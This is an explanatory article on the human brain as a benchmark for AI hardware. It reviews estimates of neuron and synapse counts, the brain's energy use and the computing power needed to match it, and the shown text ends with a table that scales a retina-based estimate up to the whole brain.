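# The human brain as a benchmark for AI hardware: computing power, energy use and durability

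## What is being compared, and what "must match" could mean

The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts, about as much as a dim light bulb. That is enough for a person to read, plan, recognise faces and keep learning for decades. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long used the brain as a yardstick for computer hardware. They ask how much computing power a machine would need to do what a brain does, how much energy it would use, and whether it would have to last and repair itself as a brain does. The answers depend on where the brain's figures come from, and at least as much on what it means for a machine to match them.

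### Neurons, synapses and spikes

Neurons are cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. Carlsmith (2020) sets out the standard account of how they work in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a long study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. A typical neuron has a cell body, branching extensions (dendrites) that receive signals, and a long extension (the axon) that carries signals away. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and chloride ions different inside and outside the cell, which produces a resting voltage of about −70 millivolts across the membrane. Incoming signals push this voltage up or down. If it rises to a threshold of around −55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and a brief electrical pulse called a spike travels down the axon.

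The axon's branches end at synapses, the junctions with other cells. A spike that reaches a synapse can make it release chemical messengers, which cross a thin gap and change the voltage of the receiving neuron. Carlsmith calls the arrival of one spike at one synapse a "spike through synapse", and most attempts to count the brain's activity use it as their unit. A synapse's weight is the size of its effect on the receiving neuron. Weights change with past activity, and neuroscientists link these changes to learning.

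This account is incomplete. Neurons also release chemicals that spread widely through the tissue, and some neurons connect through direct electrical junctions. Glia, which are non-neuronal cells about as numerous as neurons, also do some signalling. Carlsmith interviewed more than 30 experts, and one of his clearest conclusions was that present understanding of how the brain processes information is extremely limited.

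### Where the brain's figures come from

The usual figure of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 study that used a method called the isotropic fractionator. As *All brains are made of this* describes it, researchers break up preserved tissue in a detergent solution, which destroys the cells' outer membranes but leaves their nuclei whole. They then suspend the nuclei in a known volume of liquid and calculate the total from the count in a small sample. A protein marker distinguishes neurons from other cells, though not every type of neuron carries it.

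The 2009 figure is the average of only four brains, all from men, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion, as Goriely (2024) notes in *Eighty-six billion and counting*. For four data points, the 95% confidence interval of the mean is 86.1 ± 3.18 × 8.1/√4, or about 73 to 99 billion. The only other whole-brain study Goriely found used the same technique on five elderly women and gave 61 to 73 billion. The men's brains were heavier, which might explain part of the gap, but among the five women the number of neurons did not follow brain mass. Goriely concludes that nobody knows the true number. This uncertainty is tolerable for a comparison with computers, because the lowest and highest ends of the two ranges differ by a factor of 1.6, while other quantities in the comparison are uncertain by factors of ten or more.

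One of these is the number of synapses, usually put at 100 trillion to 1 quadrillion (10^14 to 10^15). Nobody has counted the synapses in a whole human brain, so researchers multiply the number of neurons by an average number of synapses per neuron. Roughly 100 billion (10^11) neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each give the usual range. *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves the product, because each synapse belongs to two neurons and would otherwise be counted twice. Halving is correct only if the average includes both incoming and outgoing connections, but a factor of two is small compared with the tenfold range.

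The 20 watts is also a calculated figure. A watt measures power, the rate of energy use, and equals one joule per second. Twenty watts for a day makes about 0.48 kilowatt-hours, or some 410 food calories. Physiologists cannot measure a brain's power use directly, so they work from its oxygen supply. In *The Nitrous Oxide Method for the Quantitative Determination of Cerebral Blood Flow*, Kety and Schmidt (1948) had volunteers breathe a little nitrous oxide. They calculated blood flow from how quickly the gas built up in blood leaving the brain, compared with blood entering it. Multiplying the flow by the drop in oxygen between artery and vein gives the brain's oxygen consumption. Stead and co-workers at Duke University soon used the technique on 20 normal young men.

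*Where Is the Oxygen?* quotes Kety's summary of such measurements, which puts the brain's oxygen use at 3.5 millilitres a minute per 100 grams. That is about 50 millilitres a minute for the whole brain, a fifth of what the body uses at rest. Burning glucose releases about 21 joules per millilitre of oxygen, so the brain uses about 17 watts, usually rounded to 20. Other published values include 12 watts, in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023), and 15 to 25 watts, in *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*.

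The brain's power use hardly varies. Raichle and Gusnard (2002), in *Appraising the brain's energy budget*, stress how constant it stays across very different mental and physical activity, and *The restless brain* reports that a task often raises it by less than 5% of the resting level. The brain therefore uses nearly all of its 20 watts whether or not it is working on a particular task. Anyone who compares the energy a person and a machine use for the same task has to decide how much of that baseline to count.

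The share of the brain's power used to handle information is much less certain. *The restless brain* reports estimates that 60–80% of the brain's energy supports signalling between neurons, but warns that their basis is uncertain. *Dialog between artificial intelligence & natural intelligence* cites an energy audit that assigns only 0.1 watts to computing in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and 3.5 watts to long-distance communication. These estimates use different definitions of computing. The full 20 watts is probably the fairest figure to compare with a computer's power at the wall socket, which also includes fans and losses in the power supply.

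### Computing power, and what the measure leaves out

The common unit for computers is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of these operations per second, just as watts are joules per second. The V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. Frontier, the fastest supercomputer when *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* appeared, performs 1.685 × 10^18 FLOP/s and draws 21 million watts, about a million times the power of a brain.

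AI systems use computation in two stages. Training sets a model's internal numbers from data, and inference runs the finished model. Training takes far more computation than a single use. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times more. An estimate of the FLOP/s needed to run a brain-like system therefore does not include the computation needed to train it. In people the two stages overlap, since a person at work is also learning.

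FLOP/s also leaves out memory and bandwidth, the speed at which data can move between parts of a machine. Carlsmith calls this a key limitation of his study. Arithmetic units sit idle if there is too little memory or data arrives too slowly. Eugene Izhikevich reported that storing all the synaptic weights in his large brain simulation would have taken 10,000 terabytes. He could not store that much, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

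An ordinary chip keeps its processor and memory apart, so every calculation involves moving data between them (Riaz, 2026, *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power as a human brain?*). In a brain, the synapse both stores the weight and applies it. Carlsmith's estimates assume that the rest of the machine can keep its arithmetic units busy. A real computer with the right FLOP/s could still fail to do the work if data reached those units too slowly.

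### Three claims in one phrase

"AI hardware must match the brain" can mean that AI needs as much computation as a brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil come closest to this view, since both forecast human-level AI largely by estimating when affordable hardware would equal the brain. Critics such as Jaron Lanier and Stuart Russell have objected that hardware is useless without the right software. Moravec and Kurzweil both accept that software is necessary, but Moravec replied that computing power sets the pace of progress. The software objection shows that brain-level hardware might not be enough in practice. A more direct challenge to the claim, which this objection leaves open, is that good software might need less computation than a brain-based estimate suggests.

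The phrase can also mean that AI hardware must be as energy-efficient as a brain. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* defends a version of this, arguing that an AI far beyond human ability is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future because, on present chips, it would need more energy than civilisation can supply. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has replied to such comparisons that raising a person takes energy too. A milder view is more common among scientists. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, want engineers to borrow the brain's energy-saving principles where they help, but do not recommend imitating the brain for its own sake. Riaz likewise expects brain-inspired chips to work alongside conventional ones. Neither view implies that a machine must be energy-efficient to be intelligent.

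The last claim is that AI hardware must be as durable and self-maintaining as a brain. *AHaH Computing* (2014) makes a similar argument: living systems continuously repair and adapt themselves, and conventional computers can imitate this only very inefficiently, because each small change means more traffic between memory and processor. One could reply that a computer doesn't need to repair itself if technicians can replace its parts and copy its data. The three claims are independent, since a machine could do the work with less computation than a brain even if it drew a thousand times the power and broke down every month.

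### Enough bricks, and the fewest bricks

Carlsmith uses an analogy with bridge-building to explain what studying the brain can establish about computation. Suppose someone wants to build a bridge over a river and wonders whether they have enough bricks. Only one such bridge exists. If it is made of brick, they can count the bricks; if it is steel, they can try to work out how many bricks would do the same job. If the answer is 100,000, they know that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not how many fewer would do, because studying one bridge does not show how efficiently a bridge can be built.

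If some number of FLOP/s would reproduce everything in the brain that matters to its performance, that number is sufficient to match the brain, but it may be far more than necessary. An AI system that does human work with a hundredth of the estimated FLOP/s therefore does not refute the estimate. Nor does a computer that has the full amount and still performs badly, because its software may be at fault. The estimate is wrong only if no possible program could match the brain's performance with that many FLOP/s, which is very hard to show.

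The argument does not require the brain to perform anything like FLOPs, but Carlsmith does assume that a sufficiently powerful conventional computer could in principle carry out the brain's cognitive tasks. He notes that some writers dispute this assumption, and he does not defend it.

### Four meanings of "equivalent"

People often quote a FLOP/s figure as the brain's "equivalent", but Carlsmith found that they seldom explain the term. Brains and computers are built differently, so the question of how many FLOP/s are equivalent to a brain has no answer until someone says what the number is for. Carlsmith groups the possible meanings into four categories.

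The simplest meaning of "must match" is the FLOP/s required to do the brain's tasks by any method. The minimum then depends on the best possible algorithms, and the brain is only indirect evidence about those. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy, suggested a partial solution. He expects that for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If he is right, the brain's computing power is near the minimum for those tasks. Carlsmith did not investigate the suggestion.

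Others mean the FLOP/s required to do the tasks in a brain-like way, but it is hard to say how brain-like the method must be. Simulating every molecule seems too strict a standard, while copying only the division of labour between the brain's two hemispheres seems too loose, since each hemisphere could then work in a completely different way from the brain's. Carlsmith finds no principled place to stop between these extremes. He points to the same problem with the MOS 6502, an early microprocessor whose design engineers know completely. It is unclear whether someone who wants to play the video game Donkey Kong "the way the 6502 does it" must copy the transistors, the logic gates or only the overall architecture, and each choice leads to a different FLOP/s requirement.

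Another meaning covers only systems that people could actually find through training or engineering. Of the measures this allows, Carlsmith prefers the FLOP/s used by the first human-built systems to perform the tasks, because it bears most directly on when such systems will appear. Estimating it, though, requires knowing what different kinds of training will produce.

The last group consists of measures based on analogies with computers, such as the number of operations the brain performs each second. That number depends on what the analyst counts as an operation. Ion channels in the brain open and close far more often than spikes pass through synapses, and brain tissue has no feature that makes either event the right unit.

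Christiano proposed checking all these definitions by applying them to an ordinary chip. A V100 performs 10^14 FLOP/s, so a good definition should give that figure. A definition that requires simulating the lowest level of the machinery fails, because simulating the V100's transistors would take far more. One definition that does well is the smallest number of FLOP/s sufficient for every useful task an ideal programmer could make the device perform. For a person, though, it is unclear whether programming means only teaching and conversation or also includes direct changes to the synapses.

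Carlsmith considers none of these meanings privileged, so he doesn't give a unique equivalent. Instead, he asks how much computing power would be enough, and thinks 10^15 FLOP/s more likely than not would be, given the right software. "Brain-equivalent compute" is best read in that sense, as an amount judged sufficient for the brain's cognitive tasks rather than a count of anything the brain itself does.

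### Requirement, proof of possibility, or target

A benchmark can serve as a requirement, a level below which AI will not work. This is the strongest use of a benchmark and the one the brain supports least, because someone would have to show that no other design could do the same work with less computation, at a higher power, or with more frequent repairs.

The brain is much better evidence of what is physically possible. It weighs 1.4 kilograms and supports human thought on about 20 watts. This does not show that a chip factory could make such an object, because evolution built the brain from cells that grow and divide, and engineers have no comparable material.

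People who buy and run computers use the brain as an economic target. *The AI trilemma* (2022) treats the choice between computing power and brain power as a trade-off across labour, capital and energy. On this view, a machine does not have to match the brain's 20 watts. A machine that draws 1,000 watts uses fifty times as much power, but at ten US cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs ten cents an hour, far less than most people's wages. If it did an hour of a person's work in an hour, its power use would hardly affect the decision to use it, and the price of the hardware would matter more. *The AI trilemma* also argues that the present use of computers is ecologically unsustainable, which the price of electricity may not reflect.

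## Estimates from counting synapses and spikes

Most published figures for the brain's computing power come from multiplying the number of synapses by the number of spikes each receives per second and by the estimated amount of arithmetic a computer needs to reproduce the effect of one spike. Estimates built up from the brain's parts in this way are called mechanistic. Carlsmith gives them more weight than any other kind, and his own comes to between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s.

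Carlsmith leaves out much of what brain cells do, such as breaking down sugar and replacing worn proteins. The reasoning came partly from Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now head of the AI company Anthropic. A process inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A program that reproduced every cell's signals would therefore perform as the brain does, whatever else it omitted. It would have to cover signalling by spikes, learning, and all other kinds of signal. Carlsmith argues that spike signalling and learning fit within 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s and that other signals add comparatively little.

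### The calculation

Carlsmith starts with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and assumes that each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spike a second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses a second. He then allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each, so the estimate ranges from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, with a midpoint of 10^15 on a logarithmic scale.

The allowance of 1 FLOP is based on a very simple model of a synapse. Because a spike either arrives or does not, a program only has to add the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage when one arrives. A standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers, but Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be precise enough, because estimates of the information a synapse's weight holds range from a fraction of a bit to about 5 bits.

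This picture leaves out the time course of the signal. The channels that open at a synapse close gradually, so the effects of successive inputs can overlap, and this overlap can determine when the neuron fires. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP to reproduce this response. Transmission is also partly random, since a spike may release no chemical messenger at all. Carlsmith expects random draws to take little computation, though the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told him it was an open question whether the brain uses this randomness in complicated ways. The upper allowance of 100 FLOP covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves some room for other omitted details.

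The computer must also work out when each neuron fires. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), a shorter account of the study, divides the same range by 10^11 neurons, which gives 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron. A Hodgkin–Huxley model, which uses differential equations to calculate the ion currents through the membrane, needs about 1.2 million FLOP/s, near the top of that range. Integrate-and-fire models, which only add up inputs until they reach a threshold, need 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s. Even these would need 5 × 10^14 to 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain, so the bottom of Carlsmith's range is possible only if the program can update neurons much less often than these models do, or use a simpler model.

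Carlsmith similarly assumes that a synapse requires computation only when a spike arrives, whereas many brain simulations update every synapse at every time step. At a thousand steps a second, such a simulation would make 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, each of which may take several FLOP. He regards this constant updating as an inefficiency that engineers could remove, but if he is wrong, the estimate rises by a few powers of ten.

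### How fast neurons fire

Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and many early estimates assumed average rates of roughly that size. Recordings from living animals mostly show 0.01 to 10 spikes a second. Even these rates may be too high, because electrodes detect active neurons more easily than quiet ones. By one estimate, over 90% of the neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent.

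The brain's energy supply provides an independent check. After a spike, the cell's pumps use ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, to push ions back across the membrane. Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, added up this energy use for rodents. They calculated that one extra spike per neuron per second would raise oxygen use by 145 millilitres an hour per 100 grams of grey matter. Kety's figure for the resting human brain is 210 millilitres an hour per 100 grams. *ATP usage on signaling in rodents*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological quantities, reproduces Attwell and Laughlin's figure for the energy used per spike, about 7 × 10^8 ATP molecules at an assumed average of 4 spikes a second.

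Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, worked backwards from the human cortex's energy supply to the number of spikes it can support. He estimated that one spike uses 2.4 × 10^9 ATP molecules, 3.3 times the rat figure, because human cortical neurons have longer branches and more synapses. Judging by its glucose consumption, the human cortex produces about 3.4 × 10^21 ATP molecules a minute, and ion pumps use half of them. The pumps use 1.3 × 10^21 a minute to keep cells at their resting voltage, which leaves 3.9 × 10^20 for moving the ions involved in spikes. Pumping these ions takes 2.2 × 10^9 molecules per spike, so across 19 billion cortical neurons the remaining ATP is enough for 0.16 spikes a second per neuron.

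The energy left for spikes is a small difference between two large numbers, so a small error in either changes it a lot. If resting cells used a fifth less energy than Lennie assumed, the energy left would support a firing rate about two-thirds higher. He therefore repeated the calculation with several values that all lower the estimated energy per spike, and got 0.94 spikes a second. Carlsmith treats that as an overestimate, which is partly why his own range stops at 1 spike a second.

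Biologists have since lowered their estimates of the energy a spike uses. Earlier energy budgets relied on measurements from the giant nerve fibre of the squid, where four times the theoretical minimum of sodium enters the cell during a spike. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, used a newer measurement from mammalian cortical neurons, where the ratio is only 1.24. In their revised budget, the spikes themselves account for 21% of the cortex's signalling energy instead of 47%. With the new ratio, Lennie's estimate rises only from 0.16 to about 0.22, because most of the energy a spike uses is spent at the synapses it reaches. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a review, argues that budgets may have underestimated the energy synapses use to recycle the packets that hold their chemical messengers, which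 would shift the estimate in the other direction.

The energy argument is good evidence against an average of 100 spikes a second. By Lennie's figures, the cortex would need 79 times its normal energy at that rate, about seven times what the whole body uses. The argument is weaker evidence for any exact value below 1, because Lennie's calculation covers only the cortex and most of the brain's neurons are elsewhere. Howarth and colleagues assume 3 spikes a second for granule cells, the small and very numerous neurons of the cerebellum. Carlsmith considers an average of 10 spikes a second less likely but possible, and it would raise his upper figure to 10^18 FLOP/s.

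### Why earlier estimates differ

Carlsmith collected earlier estimates and the numbers behind them, including estimates by the mathematician John von Neumann, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Kurzweil and Sarpeshkar. The last column of this table shows how many operations per second each synapse count would give with one spike a second and one operation per spike.

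| Estimate | What it multiplies | Cost of each event | Published result per second | At 1 spike a second and 1 operation each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Neumann, 1958 | 10^10 neurons × 14 impressions a second | 1 bit | about 10^11 bits | no synapse count |
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 synapses × 10 | 1 operation | 10^16 operations | 10^15 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 synapses × 100 | 5 bits | about 10^17 operations | 5 × 10^14 |
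| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 synapses × 200 | 1 calculation | 2 × 10^16 calculations | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^14 synapses × about 200 | 1,000 calculations | 10^19 calculations | 10^14 |
| Sarpeshkar, 2010 | 2.4 × 10^14 synapses × 5 | about 50 FLOP | 6 × 10^16 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^14 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 100 FLOP | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP | 10^14 to 10^15 |

Von Neumann's figure is low because he counted neurons rather than synapses. Allowing 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron would raise it to between 10^14 and 10^15. Kurzweil's 2005 figure is high because he allowed 1,000 calculations per spike for interactions within dendrites, and he offered it as an upper bound for simulating a personality. The other estimates differ by up to a factor of ten in synapse count and up to a factor of forty in firing rate. Carlsmith concluded that these two quantities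 also account for most of the variation in a wider group of simple estimates, which run from 10^12 to 10^17.

The rough agreement among these estimates is weak evidence that they are right, because nearly all the authors assume that a spike through a synapse is the right thing to count and that it takes very little computation to reproduce. If that is wrong, all the figures based on it are wrong. Merkle also made an estimate from the energy a spike uses as it travels along a nerve fibre, and got 2 × 10^15 synaptic operations a second. This checks the number of events, but not how much computation each one needs.

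### Dendrites, and a network that imitates one neuron

The simple calculation treats a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs. But inputs arrive along the dendrites, which contain voltage-sensitive channels, and several spikes that reach one branch together can have a greater effect than the same spikes spread across many branches. Dendrites can also produce spikes themselves. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendritic spikes were five to ten times as frequent as spikes in the cell body.

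Amodei suggested why dendrites might still add little computation. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies one non-linear step, such as a threshold, which takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. If the neuron instead has ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own non-linear step before the cell body combines the results, the total is 1,120 FLOP. A dendritic tree cannot have more such steps than inputs, so the total can rise at most about elevenfold. However, this argument depends on the program already doing one FLOP per input at every time step. Carlsmith's calculation counts FLOP only when a spike arrives. If the branches need updating every millisecond regardless of spikes, 100 or 1,000 of them could multiply his estimate by a similar factor.

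The best-known evidence that simulating a neuron takes a lot of computing power comes from Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*. The final version appeared in the journal *Neuron* in 2021, according to *Paper of the month* (2021), a notice from their research centre, ELSC in Jerusalem. The researchers fed random patterns of input to the synapses of an existing, very detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a type of large neuron, from the fifth layer of the cortex, and recorded the model's voltage and spikes. Then they trained artificial neural networks to predict this output from the same input, one millisecond at a time.

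Small networks could not predict the model cell's behavior accurately, but one with seven layers of 128 channels each could. It explained 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage and scored 0.991 at predicting spikes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then removed the cell's NMDA receptors, a type of synaptic receptor whose effect depends on the voltage already present and lasts unusually long. After that, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could predict the cell's behavior. Most of the difficulty therefore came from this receptor rather than from the model's general level of detail.

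Carlsmith calculated how much computation the seven-layer network needs. Its first layer combines 1,278 synaptic inputs over 35 time steps in 128 channels, which takes 5.7 million multiply-add operations. The other six layers take another 3.4 million. The total is roughly 10 million operations per millisecond. Each operation counts as two FLOP, so modeling one neuron takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Modeling 10^11 neurons would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, more than ten thousand times the top of Carlsmith's range.

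This would be the brain's requirement only if no smaller model could replace the network. Beniaguev and colleagues describe the network's size as an upper bound, and they published their data so that others could look for something smaller. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes an artificial neuron with internal memories that fade at different speeds. A version with a few thousand parameters could match a detailed model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell to the millisecond, where the earlier type of network had needed millions. If each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, a few thousand parameters take around 10^7 FLOP/s, and a whole brain of such neurons takes around 10^18. That is still ten times the top of Carlsmith's range, but a thousand times less than the estimate based on the seven-layer network.

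The models in both studies imitate a simulated neuron rather than a living one. No one can yet record all of a neuron's inputs at once, so no one can show that the simulation is accurate for the input a cell receives in life, or that the brain's performance depends on spikes arriving at the exact millisecond. Even if predicting a neuron takes a large network, the neuron may not compute as much as the network does. Carlsmith points out that forecasters need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but a hurricane cannot do everything a supercomputer can. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a direct test in which a single living neuron would be taught a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for a high estimate, but Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that the test would work.

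### Learning, glia and chemical signals

The brain also learns, and Carlsmith calls the computation this requires a significant source of uncertainty. If a synapse's weight changes only when spikes arrive, the program can update it at the same time as the addition, using a few more FLOP. If the weight also drifts between spikes, the program must compute while the synapse is silent. But some learning processes are slow, so the program could update them less often. The requirements of several learning models Carlsmith examined fall within 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

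He asks whether including glia, diffusing chemicals and direct electrical junctions between neurons would noticeably raise an estimate of the computing power needed that already covers spikes and learning. These could be essential to thought and still take little computation to simulate. A chemical that spreads slowly through a region and affects thousands of cells alike needs far fewer updates than the synapses there. Each of the other signals he considered is slower than a spike, less precise in where it acts, no more common, or less clearly involved in the brain's tasks. Most of the experts who had a view did not expect such signals to do the bulk of the brain's information processing.

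A few writers disagree and count activity inside cells. The philosopher Paul Thagard treated every protein as a processor and arrived at 10^21 calculations a second. The physicist Jack Tuszynski got 10^21 FLOP/s from microtubules, the protein tubes that form part of the cell's skeleton. These totals show how much activity occurs inside cells, but without evidence that it alters the signals between them, the totals are of little use for estimating the computing power needed to match the brain.

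### How much detail to simulate

Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published a set of estimates in 2008 that makes the dependence on detail explicit. Their subject was whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a particular brain into software, and they calculated a cost for each level at which someone might make the copy. Carlsmith and AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a page from a group that researches the future of AI, report these levels:

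| Level of simulation | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Activity of populations of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 |
| Electrical state of the cell membrane (electrophysiology) | 10^22 |
| Chemistry of metabolism (metabolome) | 10^25 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

The figures span 28 powers of ten because each estimates the computing power an emulation would need if it had to include a different level of detail. The range does not measure disagreement about the brain. The figures are also rough. Carlsmith notes that the one for individual spikes does not follow from the method used for the rest. With 10^15 items, 10 FLOP per item at each time step and 1,000 time steps a second, it should be 10^19 FLOP per second.

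In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, the consensus was that an emulation would need a level of detail between individual spikes and metabolism, which would take 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. That is well above Carlsmith's range, but he points out that the attendees are probably not typical of neuroscientists. An emulation also has to reproduce one particular brain, while a machine that only has to perform the same tasks may be able to leave out much of what makes that brain individual.

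### Reasons the figure may be too high

Noise is one reason to think that even a spike-by-spike model contains more detail than it needs to match the brain's performance. When Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman changed a single spike among millions in a large simulation, the whole firing pattern changed within half a second. Random events constantly shift the timing of spikes in real brains, yet people still think coherently. In many circuits, a neuron's average firing rate therefore probably matters more than its exact spikes, and a program could calculate that rate with less computation. Exact timing does matter in some circuits. Owls, for example, locate sounds by differences in spike timing of less than a millisecond.

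Many different arrangements of neurons can also do the same job. About 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and their relatives produce a rhythm that drives the animal's muscles. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit and found that very different synapse strengths and cell properties produced nearly the same rhythm. A machine that only had to produce the rhythm might not need to simulate neurons at all. Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, cautioned that its biological machinery also lets the animal change smoothly from one rhythm to another, which most computational models cannot do.

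A neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions shows how much computation a simpler model could save. The electrical behaviour of its dendrites and cell body seems to carry out a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition. A detailed model would need many thousands of FLOP to reproduce this, but a program could do the three operations directly. Researchers understand this cell because its task is simple and they can measure its inputs. They don't know whether most of the cortex could be simplified as much, and the circuits they have managed to simplify may be the ones that were simple to begin with.

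A more general reason is that the brain evolved under constraints. It has to fit inside a skull, grow from instructions in a genome, and run on the energy an animal can find. Its parts are slow and unreliable compared with electronics, and evolution cannot start again with a new design. Carlsmith infers that an engineer without these limits might find more efficient methods. But the same limits also favor efficient brains, so they do not show how much more efficient those methods could be.

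### Carlsmith's probabilities and his experts

Carlsmith finds the arguments for a lower figure more convincing than those for a higher one. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at under 10%. Both probabilities express his personal confidence.

Carlsmith is a philosopher by training and relied heavily on the specialists he interviewed, who disagreed. Some started from simple models that had worked in a few cases and wanted a strong reason to add anything, while others started from the full complexity of the cell and wanted proof that any of it could be left out. Neuroscience can rarely supply either, so a specialist's answer depended largely on where they started. The sample was also not representative. Carlsmith spoke to people with relevant expertise who were willing to discuss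 the question, often on the recommendation of other interviewees or colleagues, and he thinks this probably favoured those sympathetic to lower figures. His figure of 10^15 is best treated as one person's careful judgement, which could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

### Uses and revisions since 2025

Researchers are still revising the single-neuron part of the estimate. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) uses networks of artificial neurons with fading memories to compare two ways of adding computing power: adding memory units to each neuron while keeping the number of neurons fixed, and the reverse. It also varies which parts of the sensory input each neuron receives, and concludes that the value of a well-chosen set of inputs depends on how complex the neuron is. If this holds in brains, the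 complexity a neuron needs would depend on its wiring, so an estimate of computation per neuron based on a neuron in isolation, like the one from the seven-layer network, could mislead.

People who need a figure for the brain's computing power in another calculation generally take one from the existing literature. To express the world's computing capacity in human brains, Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, used 10^16 FLOP/s per brain and gave the published range as 10^15 to 10^17. Sharma explains the range by what each estimate includes. The low estimates count spikes through synapses, and the higher ones also count dendrites, glia and slow chemical signals. The low end of Carlsmith's range is a hundred times lower than Sharma's, mainly because he uses lower firing rates.

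In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a forecast for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Shiller (2026) considers using the same kind of conversion to estimate how many AI systems with mind-like traits there will be. Counting basic operations avoids deciding where one system ends and another begins. But Shiller prefers to count systems by the roles they fill, partly because a total number of operations means little unless we know what different amounts of computation represent.

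Comparisons between computers and brains can depend heavily on how much computing power a brain is assumed to need. Sharma estimates that the world's data centres had between 1.8 × 10^21 and 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s available for machine learning in 2024. That equals 180,000 to 1.1 million brains using Sharma's own figure for one brain, ten times as many using Carlsmith's best guess, and between 2 and 11 if a brain needs 10^21 FLOP/s. Sharma gives the peak speed of one of Nvidia's 2026 accelerators as about 5 × 10^16 operations a second, at 4-bit precision and with a method that skips zeros. On paper, that is fifty times Carlsmith's best guess for a brain, but a forty-thousandth of what the brain would need if every neuron required its own seven-layer network.

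## Estimates from machines that do part of the brain's work

A functional estimate starts from a machine that already does the job of some region of the brain, so the analyst doesn't have to decide which details of a neuron matter. The analyst works out how many FLOP/s the machine uses and divides by the region's share of the brain. If a program needed 10^10 FLOP/s to do the job of a region that made up 1% of the brain, the estimate for the whole brain would be 10^12 FLOP/s.

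These estimates divide the machine's computing power by the fraction of the brain that does the same work. This is valid only if the machine does all of that region's work and the rest of the brain needs about as much computation for its size. Most attempts use the retina or the visual cortex. The retina's job is fairly well understood, but its tissue may be unlike the rest of the brain. The visual cortex is more typical tissue, but nobody knows how much of it does the machine's job.

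### The retina

The retina is a thin layer of neural tissue at the back of the eye. It does the first stage of visual processing and sends the results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, the axons of retinal ganglion cells. Moravec treated this processing as the detection of edges and motion. In his experience with robot vision, each detection took about 100 calculations. He divided the visual field into a million patches, one for each fibre, and allowed ten detections a second per patch, because people cannot distinguish separate images that arrive faster than that. This gives an estimate of 10^6 × 10 × 100, or 10^9, calculations a second for the retina.

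The next step is to multiply by the size of the brain relative to the retina, which depends on what one measures. Carlsmith compares several measures and applies them to Moravec's figure and to newer, higher ones from neural networks:

| Measure of size | Brain relative to retina | Brain, from Moravec's 10^9 | Brain, from networks' 10^13 to 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^18 |
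| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 to 4 × 10^17 |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^19 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^20 |

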